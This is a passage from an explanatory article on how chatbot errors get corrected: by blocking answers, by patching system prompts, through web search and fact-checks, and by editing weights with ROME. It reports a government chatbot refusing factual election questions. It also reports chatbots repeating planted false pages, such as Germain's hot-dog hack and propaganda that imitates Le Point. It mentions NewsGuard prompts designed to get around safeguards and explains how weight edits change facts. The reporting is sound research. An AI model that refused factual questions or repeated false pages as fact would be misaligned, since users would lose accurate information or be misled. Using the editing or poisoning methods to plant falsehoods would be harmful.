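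Google did not concede that the summaries were wrong. It told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. According to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*, it also told the Guardian, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search". Google's claim and the Guardian's can both be true. A laboratory's normal range covers the results of most healthy people in some reference group, so a number in a summary may be right for one group and mislead a reader from another. The Guardian also objected largely to what the liver summaries left out. A block lets a company stop the criticism without saying whether the critics were right, and it gives outsiders no corrected answer to check.

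Google had the milder option of keeping the summary and adding the context or a warning. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the summaries carried no disclaimer when users first saw the medical advice. A general warning would also have reached people asking about kidneys or thyroids, but it would not have told anyone which range applied to them.

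Two blocked searches are a tiny fraction of the health questions Google answers. By December 2025, 89% of healthcare search terms produced an AI Overview, according to a search-marketing firm's figures reported in EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, called the removal "excellent news" but said that Google could shut off the summary for a single search without "tackling the bigger issue of AI Overviews for health".

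Google can remove AI summaries from a whole category of searches. *Healthcare and AI Overviews*, from the marketing firm BrightEdge, reports that Google tried the summaries on searches for local doctors, such as "dermatologist near me", and then withdrew them completely. By December 2025, none of those searches in BrightEdge's data had one. The firm inferred Google's policy from the results pages, but a drop to zero across a category is unlikely to be an accident.

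Google loses little by withdrawing summaries when someone is looking for a dermatologist, because a map and a list of clinics are enough. Blocking summaries for all questions about test results would remove many accurate and useful ones along with the misleading ones. Google's narrower approach keeps the accurate summaries but leaves misleading ones in place until a journalist happens to find them.

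### The America.gov chatbot

A refusal can also replace a correct answer. On September 29, 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions using official government sources. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Reporters promptly asked the chatbot about claims that Trump often makes. It answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

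*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the chatbot stopped answering some questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the election, it said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same response about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) also reported the change that day. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, dates the change to September 30, when the chatbot refused to answer a question about voter fraud that it had answered the day before.

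The chatbot did not simply switch from answering to refusing. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tracked the chatbot's responses to a question about grocery prices through the first day. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, compared results with colleagues at Axios on the second day.

| When | Subject | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, morning | Whether grocery prices had fallen sharply | Answered: they had not | Legum |
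| September 29, during the launch | 2020 election, impeachments, convictions | Refused | Weissert |
| September 29, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| September 29, evening | Similar factual questions | Answered | Legum |
| September 30, morning | Who won in 2020 | Refused for Lotz and an editor in New Jersey; answered for a colleague in Arkansas | Lotz |
| September 30 | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered: it was not | The Straits Times |
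| September 30, when Axios published its article | Who won in 2020 | Answered: Biden | Lotz |

Nobody has confirmed the cause. The headline on Weissert's article attributes the change to the White House, but the text doesn't establish who or what was responsible. The White House told reporters only that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately respond to Axios's questions about the chatbot's restrictions. The chatbot refused to share its instructions, though its account of them would have been poor evidence.

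David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz innocent explanations. A factual question about an election may be so close to what the model treats as too political that whether it answers is down to chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently. According to the site, it may store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so one refusal could reach many people. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the restrictions might also be steering the output towards what the president or his party wants.

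Chance alone does not explain the first day's refusals well. They started within hours of the launch and affected several subjects at about the same time, which looks more like the effect of a new instruction or filter. But an operator determined to suppress the election result probably would not have let it return the next afternoon. One guess that fits the reports is that somebody made a hurried change and later relaxed it, and that stored answers caused some of the differences between users.

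An instruction to avoid politics leaves the model to determine what counts as political, and the inflation answer suggests that it can treat similar questions differently. The chatbot cited official consumer-price figures when it contradicted Trump on inflation, and the winner of a presidential election is also a matter of official record. Wording may have mattered too, since a reporter in Florida got different responses after asking who had won the election and then what federal sources said about who had won.

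If the attention did prompt the change, publicity removed correct statements in the same way that it removes false ones. A topic block suppresses true and false answers alike, and the public can't tell from a refusal which kind it has lost. Medical experts supported the critics of the liver summaries, but publicity can lead to a block without expert support.

### Correcting an answer with added text

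A block leaves the user without an answer, whereas a system prompt can supply a better one. It works because a language model computes every piece of its reply from all the text that comes before it. Let *s* be the system prompt, *q* the user's question and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on the successive pieces of the reply. The probability of a particular reply is

*P*(*y* given *s*, *q*) = *P*(*y*₁ given *s*, *q*) × *P*(*y*₂ given *s*, *q*, *y*₁) × *P*(*y*₃ given *s*, *q*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

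The weights determine how the model computes each of these probabilities, and they stay fixed. But *s* appears in every term, so adding a sentence to the system prompt can make one reply much more likely and another much less likely. If the prompt names the current president, the model can take the name from there. Its training included many texts in which a later passage repeats a fact from an earlier one, so it has learned to do the same. Removing the sentence restores the old probabilities.

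Anthropic's published prompts contain several corrections of this kind. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 included the statement that "Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 elections" and an instruction not to mention this unless it was relevant. The instruction was necessary because a system prompt precedes every conversation, including those unrelated to the election. In knowledge-editing terms, the statement serves efficacy, which means that the model gives the corrected fact when asked, and the instruction serves locality, which means that the correction doesn't affect unrelated answers.

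An instruction can also target a known weakness by giving the model a procedure instead of a fact. In 2024 people enjoyed showing that chatbots miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". Anthropic's February 2025 prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that when someone asks Claude to count words or letters, "it thinks step by step before answering". This procedure applied to any word, whereas a line stating that "strawberry" has three *r*'s would have fixed only that word. Anthropic's prompts for its next generation of models, three months later, no longer included the instruction, possibly because training had made it unnecessary.

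In July 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, was unusually open about how it fixed a fault in its Grok 4 model. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about an earlier scandal and answered "MechaHitler". The company explained the fault publicly, changed the system prompt and published the new text, which instructed the model to distrust outside web sources on questions about its own identity. The instruction covered more than the surname, and it relied on the model to recognise which questions were about its identity.

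Models don't always follow the instruction that should take priority. Jo cites a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues in which six models received conflicting instructions about the format of an answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed the instruction designated as the priority only 63.8% of the time. Newer models are probably better at this, but a system prompt still only influences a reply, whereas an exact-match filter does the same thing every time.

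### Two experiments with the car-wash question

Jo, an independent researcher who works on InterviewMate, measured how well an added instruction corrects a known mistake. The test used a question that had already spread online, in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but several leading models recommended walking.

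In the first experiment in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of six conditions, with some randomness allowed in its word choice. The most useful instruction, taken from job interview advice, was to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

| Text before the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
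|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| The role and the four reasoning steps | 17 |
| The role, the four steps and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and some simulated retrieved background | 20 |

The facts alone helped surprisingly little. Only 6 of the 20 answers were right, even though the facts placed the user at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway, which is enough to solve the puzzle. Most of the wrong answers were based on distance and didn't account for the need to get the car to the car wash.

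The reasoning steps seem to have worked because the model had to write down the task before it gave a recommendation. Under that condition, the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. The model generates the rest of its reply from text that includes the stated task, so once that task mentions the car, "drive" becomes the likely continuation. An operator who mistakes a reasoning failure for a missing fact may therefore add the right information and still get the wrong answer.

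A user can also add text. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, the model with no system prompt corrected itself 95% of the time. But only someone who already suspected that the answer was wrong would think to ask this leading question.

Prompts in deployed products are seldom as short as the ten lines that held the four steps. InterviewMate's prompt had grown past 60 lines over several months as it accumulated rules about tone, length and the exact use of numbers. In the follow-up, Jo tested the same four steps inside that production prompt, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model gave 20 correct answers out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a repeat. With the long prompt, it gave 0 out of 20 when the prompt contained one job candidate's profile and 6 out of 20 when it contained another's.

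Jo blames instructions that push the model to answer first and reason afterwards, such as "Lead with specifics". In a separate trial, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. This sound reasoning came too late to change the opening line, which is the part a hurried user reads.

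The evidence points more to conflict between instructions than to complexity, the cause given in the paper's title. In the first experiment, the condition with the most added text did best. In the follow-up, the two long prompts had the same rules and differed only in the candidate's profile, yet one did significantly better than the other. A direct test would have been to delete only "Lead with specifics", but Jo did not run it. The experiment also did not include prompts of 20, 30 or 40 lines, which could have shown whether performance declines gradually with length.

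Length may well matter too. Jo cites work by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 leading models up to 500 simple instructions at once, each to include a certain keyword. With 500 instructions, even the best models followed only 68% of them. Jo suggests this may be because instructions compete for attention, the mechanism that gives each earlier piece of text a larger or smaller share in computing the next one. The shares add up to one, so more text leaves less, on average, for each instruction. Jo did not measure attention in the model.

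The samples are small, so the true success rates are uncertain. By a standard calculation, 0 out of 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 17%, and 6 out of 20 with anything from about 12% to 54%. The gap between the short prompt and the long ones is still far too large to be chance. A bigger limitation is that both experiments used one question and one family of models. The follow-up also ran without Sonnet 4.6's extended thinking, which lets the model reason before its visible reply and might have prevented the mistake. Jo never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without a system prompt, so the newer model may not have needed the four steps to get its perfect score with the short prompt.

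Even so, the follow-up describes a realistic way for a patch to fail. Each addition to InterviewMate's prompt was reasonable, and none removed the four steps. An operator who adds a line after every publicised error builds up a prompt in much the same way, and a new line can weaken an old fix even when the wording of that fix stays the same. Operators can guard against this by keeping the old test questions and asking them again after every change. Jo discovered the problem only because the car-wash question happened to come up in routine testing.

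## Corrections that arrive through web search

A correction published on the web can reach a chatbot without any action by its developer, unlike a filter or a new line in a system prompt. In 2026 people shared an AI-generated picture of a cabin window as though it came from a Ryanair flight that was in the news. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok, ChatGPT and one of Google's Gemini models about the picture, all three answered that it was real. Full Fact then published an article identifying it as a fake, and all three gave the right answer when asked again. Their developers may have done nothing, since the models could find the new article by searching the web.

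### How a page gets into an answer

A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, first has to copy the article. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell particular crawlers to stay away, and some companies obey it more strictly than others. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News articles over two weeks in February 2026. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its articles without permission, so the gap probably reflects compliance at least as much as search quality. A correction that appeared only on the BBC's site could reach Grok's users but not Claude's. But other sites usually repeat the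 facts, and Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly.

The search engine then adds the article to its index, the stored copy of pages that it searches instead of the live web. A new article may take minutes or days to appear there, and the index may keep the old version of a page after its owner corrects it. Coverage also varies by language. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), all six chatbots did worst on questions in Hindi, with an average of 79.3% correct against 89% to 91% in the other five languages. For the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English industry page that gave 10–12%. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have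 exaggerated the preference for English pages.

Chatbots can sometimes find corrections published in another language. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, described conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the Turkish article and summarised it for him.

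When a user asks a question, the system turns it into one or more search queries, and the search engine ranks the matching pages. A single correction is ranked against every copy of the rumour it corrects. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

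The user's wording also affects the search, and people who believe a rumour tend to phrase their questions as if it were true. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about American and Canadian news, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 19%, and it accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Grok 4's accuracy fell only from 96% to 70%, often because its search found the right facts even when it hadn't detected the error. The researchers designed these questions to mislead the models, so users' ordinary mistakes probably reduce accuracy less.

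The search system passes the model only a few results, and often only short passages from each. This is a problem for fact-checks, which have to repeat a false claim to reject it. A passage that contains the claim but stops before the verdict could make the model more likely to repeat the error.

The model receives the chosen passages with the question and has to weigh the passages against each other and against what it learned in training. It may also add a claim that none of the passages supports. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, NPR reported.

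Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause, which roughly shows where a correction is most likely to fail.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 581 | 38.8% |
| The search found a related page with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The answer was in an unusable format | 137 | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
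| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 49 | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right page. The exact shares are uncertain, because three language models sorted the errors and all three agreed on only 54.5% of cases. An answer also counted as wrong if it differed from the BBC article, even when another reputable page supported it. In a separate test, accuracy on the American and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points without search. Search also can't help if the system doesn't use it, which is apparently what happened when ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro.

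### When the page contradicts the weights

A correction that reaches the model still has to outweigh what the model learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied this contest using false statements. They told a model that the capital of Poland is London, asked it for the capital of Poland and compared two probabilities:

*P*(London given the prompt) and *P*(Warsaw given the prompt)

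The model is following the text in its prompt if London is more probable than Warsaw, and its weights if the reverse is true. The researchers built 47,299 prompts of this kind about capitals, added smaller sets about subjects such as authors and company founders, and ran them on 31 openly available models.

Larger models tended to rely more on their weights, partly because the smaller ones had often never learned the fact. The wording of the question could matter far more than size. In one model, rephrasing the question changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points, although the false statement stayed the same. All 31 models were more likely to follow the false claim when it was elaborated in a fluent passage of roughly 90 words than when it was stated in a bare sentence, with a median increase of 19 points. If the same holds for true claims, an article that explains a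 correction should work better than a one-line notice.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, for example to follow instructions. This further training also raised reliance on memory by 21 points in one family of models and lowered it by 13 in another. An update meant for something else could therefore make a chatbot more or less likely to use corrections.

These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which seem to defer to supplied text very readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and put one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer first and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell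 to 85.1% and 84.0%. Pasting in a fact-check after a wrong answer creates much the same situation, so a correction may work better if the system retrieves it before the model first replies.

In the version where the model had already answered, well-known facts were harder to overturn. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views, *v*, and fitted the equation

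log(odds of following the sentence) = *α* + *β* × log(*v* + 1)

where *α* is a constant and *β* was between −0.38 and −0.50, depending on the model. Claude's *β* was −0.39. If the logarithms are natural ones, multiplying the page views by ten cuts Claude's odds of following the sentence by about 60%. Instructions had an even larger effect. Models told to answer from the document followed it almost every time, but when told to use their own knowledge they followed it only 6% to 71% of the time. A line in a system prompt could thus decide whether a retrieved correction has any effect.

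News corrections may face more resistance than these results suggest. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. These traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, as a measure of change. But a film's director doesn't change however often people edit the film's entry, so that test has little bearing on the news.

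When a system does deliver a relevant fact-check, the model usually makes good use of it. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and all six ratings count equally. According to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best-performing setup scored 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, and 0.27 without them. The models were partly copying published verdicts, so the test is weak evidence of their judgement, but fact-checkers hope chatbots will do exactly that. Ordinary web search helped much less. OpenAI's models improved moderately with it, while Google's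 rarely found useful sources.

### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact tracked whether published corrections reached chatbot answers. From February 2026, reporters about to publish a fact-check wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, and asked again after the article came out. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors.

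That total appears to combine 33 entries from before publication with 6 from after it, so it doesn't mean errors fell from 39 to 6. One entry can cover several models, and if each model is counted separately, Full Fact lists 60 wrong answers before publication and 7 afterwards. The table shows the cases in which Full Fact reports at least one later result.

| Error before the fact-check | Models that made it | After the fact-check |
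|---|---|---|
| Fake Ryanair window picture is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All correct |
| Green Party campaign video in Bengali shows an election celebration | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both correct |
| An unrelated lease notice shows early preparations for a government office, "Number 10 North" | Grok | Correct |
| AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire is real | Grok | Correct, using the fact-check |
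| The commentator Katie Hopkins confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, using the fact-check |
| AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Grok correct; both Gemini models still wrong |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok still wrong |
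| AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest is real | Grok | Still wrong |
| Video of a September 2025 march shows one in May 2026 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
| Real footage of a 2020 market fire is AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Still wrong |
| New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that the UK had "lost its moral compass" | Grok | Corrected, but with a new error |

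These cases give a later result for 16 of the 60 wrong answers. Ten became correct and six did not. Full Fact does not say whether it repeated every question. If it did, and its second list is complete, the other 44 also became correct, bringing the total to 54 of 60, or 90%.

The errors that persisted all involved pictures or video. To use a fact-check about a picture, a system has to match the picture in the user's link to the one the article describes, and a search that matches words may fail to do this. But most of the errors that went away also involved pictures or video, so this can only be part of the explanation.

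The Mamdani case shows how an answer can improve in one place and get worse in another. Full Fact had asked whether Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had banned Mamdani from the UK. Grok correctly answered that he hadn't, but added the false quotation. After the fact-check appeared, Grok dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Mamdani took office in January 2026, after Grok 4's release, so the new error may have come from outdated weights. In knowledge-editing terms, the correction had efficacy but poor locality. A chatbot writes its whole answer afresh each time, so a web page that corrects one sentence may not prevent new errors in the others.

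The trial cannot show how many of the corrections the fact-checks caused, because Full Fact did not follow a comparison group of false claims that it left unchecked. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, whatever is on the web. Anyone who picks out its wrong answers and asks again will find that 70% of them have "corrected" themselves. Other news outlets may also have debunked the same rumours between the two tests. A better estimate would be

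effect of fact-checks = share corrected among checked claims − share corrected among similar unchecked claims

and asking each question ten times on each occasion would show how much of the change was chance. Full Fact has evidence of its own that answers vary. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but there were some clear failures of consistency.

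The best evidence that the fact-checks had an effect is that several corrected answers cited or used them. The developers are also less likely than in most cases to have fixed the errors deliberately, because the articles were mainly about online rumours and the developers had little reason to notice individual chatbot errors until Full Fact contacted them.

Full Fact also doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the trial's 33 entries.

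OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' developer interfaces, and OpenAI said this was not how consumers typically experience ChatGPT. It also said that giving the models links to social media posts, instead of the image or video files, mattered to the results. Google said that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models" through a channel that isn't representative of how most people use AI. It said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". X did not respond to questions about Grok.

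OpenAI's point about links is serious, since a model that can't open a post has to answer without its contents, but real users do paste such links. Google's complaint about old models applies to Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation, appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries and two of the later ones. Google's retest also came after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably already online. The retest therefore suggests that corrections reach the consumer product, but not that the product would have been right without them.

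### NewsGuard's audits

Web search also exposes chatbots to the false claims that fact-checkers write about. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false stories, regularly tests how chatbots handle such claims. For each claim, it uses a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt that tries to get around the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results for ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025.

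| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent news now answer them using online information that includes deliberate propaganda. But the chatbots also rejected more false claims than before, and NewsGuard (2025) notes that its broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%.

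False answers rose partly because the chatbots answered more often. In August 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the falsehood in 18% of them, which is 26% of the answers they gave. If they had answered every prompt equally well a year later, the rate would have risen from 18% to 26%, which is a little under half of the actual 17-point increase. The remaining nine points could be due to bad search results, or the prompts that chatbots used to decline may have been the hardest. Claude's rate did not change over the year, although Anthropic added web search to it, so search does not always make a chatbot repeat more falsehoods.

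The choice of month also matters. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found a false-claim rate of only 20%, with 5% refusals. If NewsGuard had made its comparison a month earlier, it could have reported little change. Each audit uses a small set of current rumours, and one unusually convincing hoax can raise the rate for every chatbot.

The rate has since fallen from its August 2025 level, though perhaps by no more than it usually varies from month to month. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, when 11 chatbots were tested on ten false claims. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary, released in June, gives no overall rate.

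In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, whereas the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. The results are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's regular audits because this test left out the malicious prompts used in those audits.

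### False pages

Web search can bring a false page into an answer just as it can bring in a correction. Models that defer to supplied text as readily as those in Jeripity Venkata's experiment depend heavily on search and ranking to keep false pages out. Propagandists can exploit this by publishing the same story on many sites or by imitating a trusted publication.

One example from NPR's test involved a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. *Le Point* had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video. When asked about the claim, Meta AI said it came "from a report by French magazine Le Point". It added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian governments.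 This warning was accurate, but it did not tell readers that the report was fake, and many would have stopped reading before reaching it.

Meta told NPR that it has protections "at every stage", from filtering training data to safety training, and that the work will never be finished. It did not announce a specific fix. Microsoft now blocks its AI summaries for the failed searches NPR shared with it, as Google did for the liver-test searches. Google disputed the method and called the questions rare, but said it had already updated some of the responses. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, said it continuously fixes answers that users flag.

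Publicity about a false web page can also correct the AI answers based on it. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (Germain) reported that ChatGPT and Google then repeated the claim to anyone who asked. Later that month an anonymous reader asked Grok the same question and posted the reply under *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Grok still named Germain as the champion, but it described the hot dog page as "deliberately fake" and explained how he had used it to fool other chatbots.

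## Editing a fact in the model's weights

Knowledge editing aims to alter a single fact by changing a model's weights, which stay the same when a chatbot finds a correction on the web. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe such edits as "patches to adjust model behavior after deployment". Their example is a model trained in 2019, which might still name Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson replaced her.

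Editing is better suited to outdated facts and learned falsehoods than to errors like those in the Millbank and Holmen cases, where the weights probably contained no false claim to overwrite.

Researchers developed the main techniques between 2021 and 2024, on models far smaller than today's leading chatbots. Methods published in 2026 still build on those techniques.

### Facts as keys and values

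Researchers who study model editing usually write a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of subject, relation and object. In the earlier example of a hypothetical shipping company, the model has learned (Halvorsen Lines, chief executive, Ruth Amadi), and the developer wants to change only the object, to get (Halvorsen Lines, chief executive, Piotr Lenz).

To see where such a change could go, it helps to know what happens inside a layer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

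new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward network contains two matrices. The first turns the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A simple function then adjusts each number, reducing many to zero or close to it. The second matrix, *W*, multiplies the list to produce the network's output.

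In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues argued that this works like a memory. Multiplying a matrix by a vector adds up the matrix's columns, each scaled by the matching entry in the vector. If each entry in the long list measures how strongly a certain pattern is present in the text, the matching column of *W* holds what the network retrieves when it detects that pattern.

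Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, simplified this picture. They treated the whole list as one key, *k*, and the whole output as one value, *v*, so that

*Wk* = *v*

At the end of the name "Halvorsen Lines", *k* represents the company and *v* contains the information the layer retrieves about it. The same numbers in *W* have to produce the right value for every key, so editing one fact can disturb another.

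To find the layers that do this recalling, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They took 1,000 facts the model knew and ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", recording all the vectors inside the model. They then added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the original vectors. Restoring the most influential vector at the last token of the name raised the average probability to 19.5%.

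These influential vectors were concentrated in the middle layers, where the feed-forward networks contributed more than attention did. By the last token of a name, the model has processed the whole name and can retrieve what it has learned about the person or thing named. In some names, an earlier token was decisive. For "Windows Media Player", it was "Windows", which is enough to identify Microsoft.

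Causal tracing shows where information passes through a model, which may not be where the weights store it or where an edit works best. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, cite earlier evidence that causal tracing is a poor predictor of where to edit. They also compared models before and after successful edits and found that the new answer got most of its support from attention in the middle and later layers, even when the method had changed only feed-forward weights. The key-value description is therefore a useful approximation, but an edit to one layer depends on the rest of the model to turn the new value into an answer.

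### ROME's update

Meng and colleagues used the key-value picture to build an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME first computes the subject's key and the new value, then changes *W* in one middle layer so that the key produces that value.

The key, *k*∗, comes from running the subject's name through the model after about 50 short random openings and averaging the results at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

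ROME finds the value, *v*∗, through a search that leaves the weights unchanged. It temporarily replaces the layer's output with a trial vector and adjusts that vector until the model completes "The chief executive of Halvorsen Lines is" with "Piotr Lenz". The search also penalises any vector that changes how the model continues "Halvorsen Lines is a", so that the model still describes the company as a shipping line.

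The key represents the company but not the question about it, so the value has to carry both the relation and Lenz's name. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that a model edited this way may learn the cruder rule of answering "Lenz" whenever the company comes up.

ROME can now calculate the new matrix, *W*′. Write it as *W* + *D*, where *D* is the change. The old matrix gives *Wk*∗ instead of *v*∗, which leaves a gap

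*g* = *v*∗ − *Wk*∗

and *D* has to close it, so *Dk*∗ = *g*. Many different matrices would do this. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the values of the keys already in the store, *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on. Each stored value moves by *Dkᵢ*, and ROME minimises the sum of the squared lengths of these movements. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made *W* the best fit to the stored pairs, in which case this also keeps the total error as small as possible.

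The calculation can treat each row of *D* separately. Let *d* be one row, written as a vector, and let *gⱼ* be the matching entry of *g*. The symbol ᵀ lays a vector on its side, so that *d*ᵀ*k* means "multiply the matching entries of *d* and *k* and add up the results", which gives a single number. The row has to satisfy *d*ᵀ*k*∗ = *gⱼ*, and the disturbance it causes is

(*d*ᵀ*k*₁)² + (*d*ᵀ*k*₂)² + … = *d*ᵀ*Cd*

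Here *C* is a square matrix that summarises the stored keys. The number in its first row and second column, for example, is the product of a key's first and second entries, summed over all the keys. *C* therefore records which entries of the keys tend to be large together.

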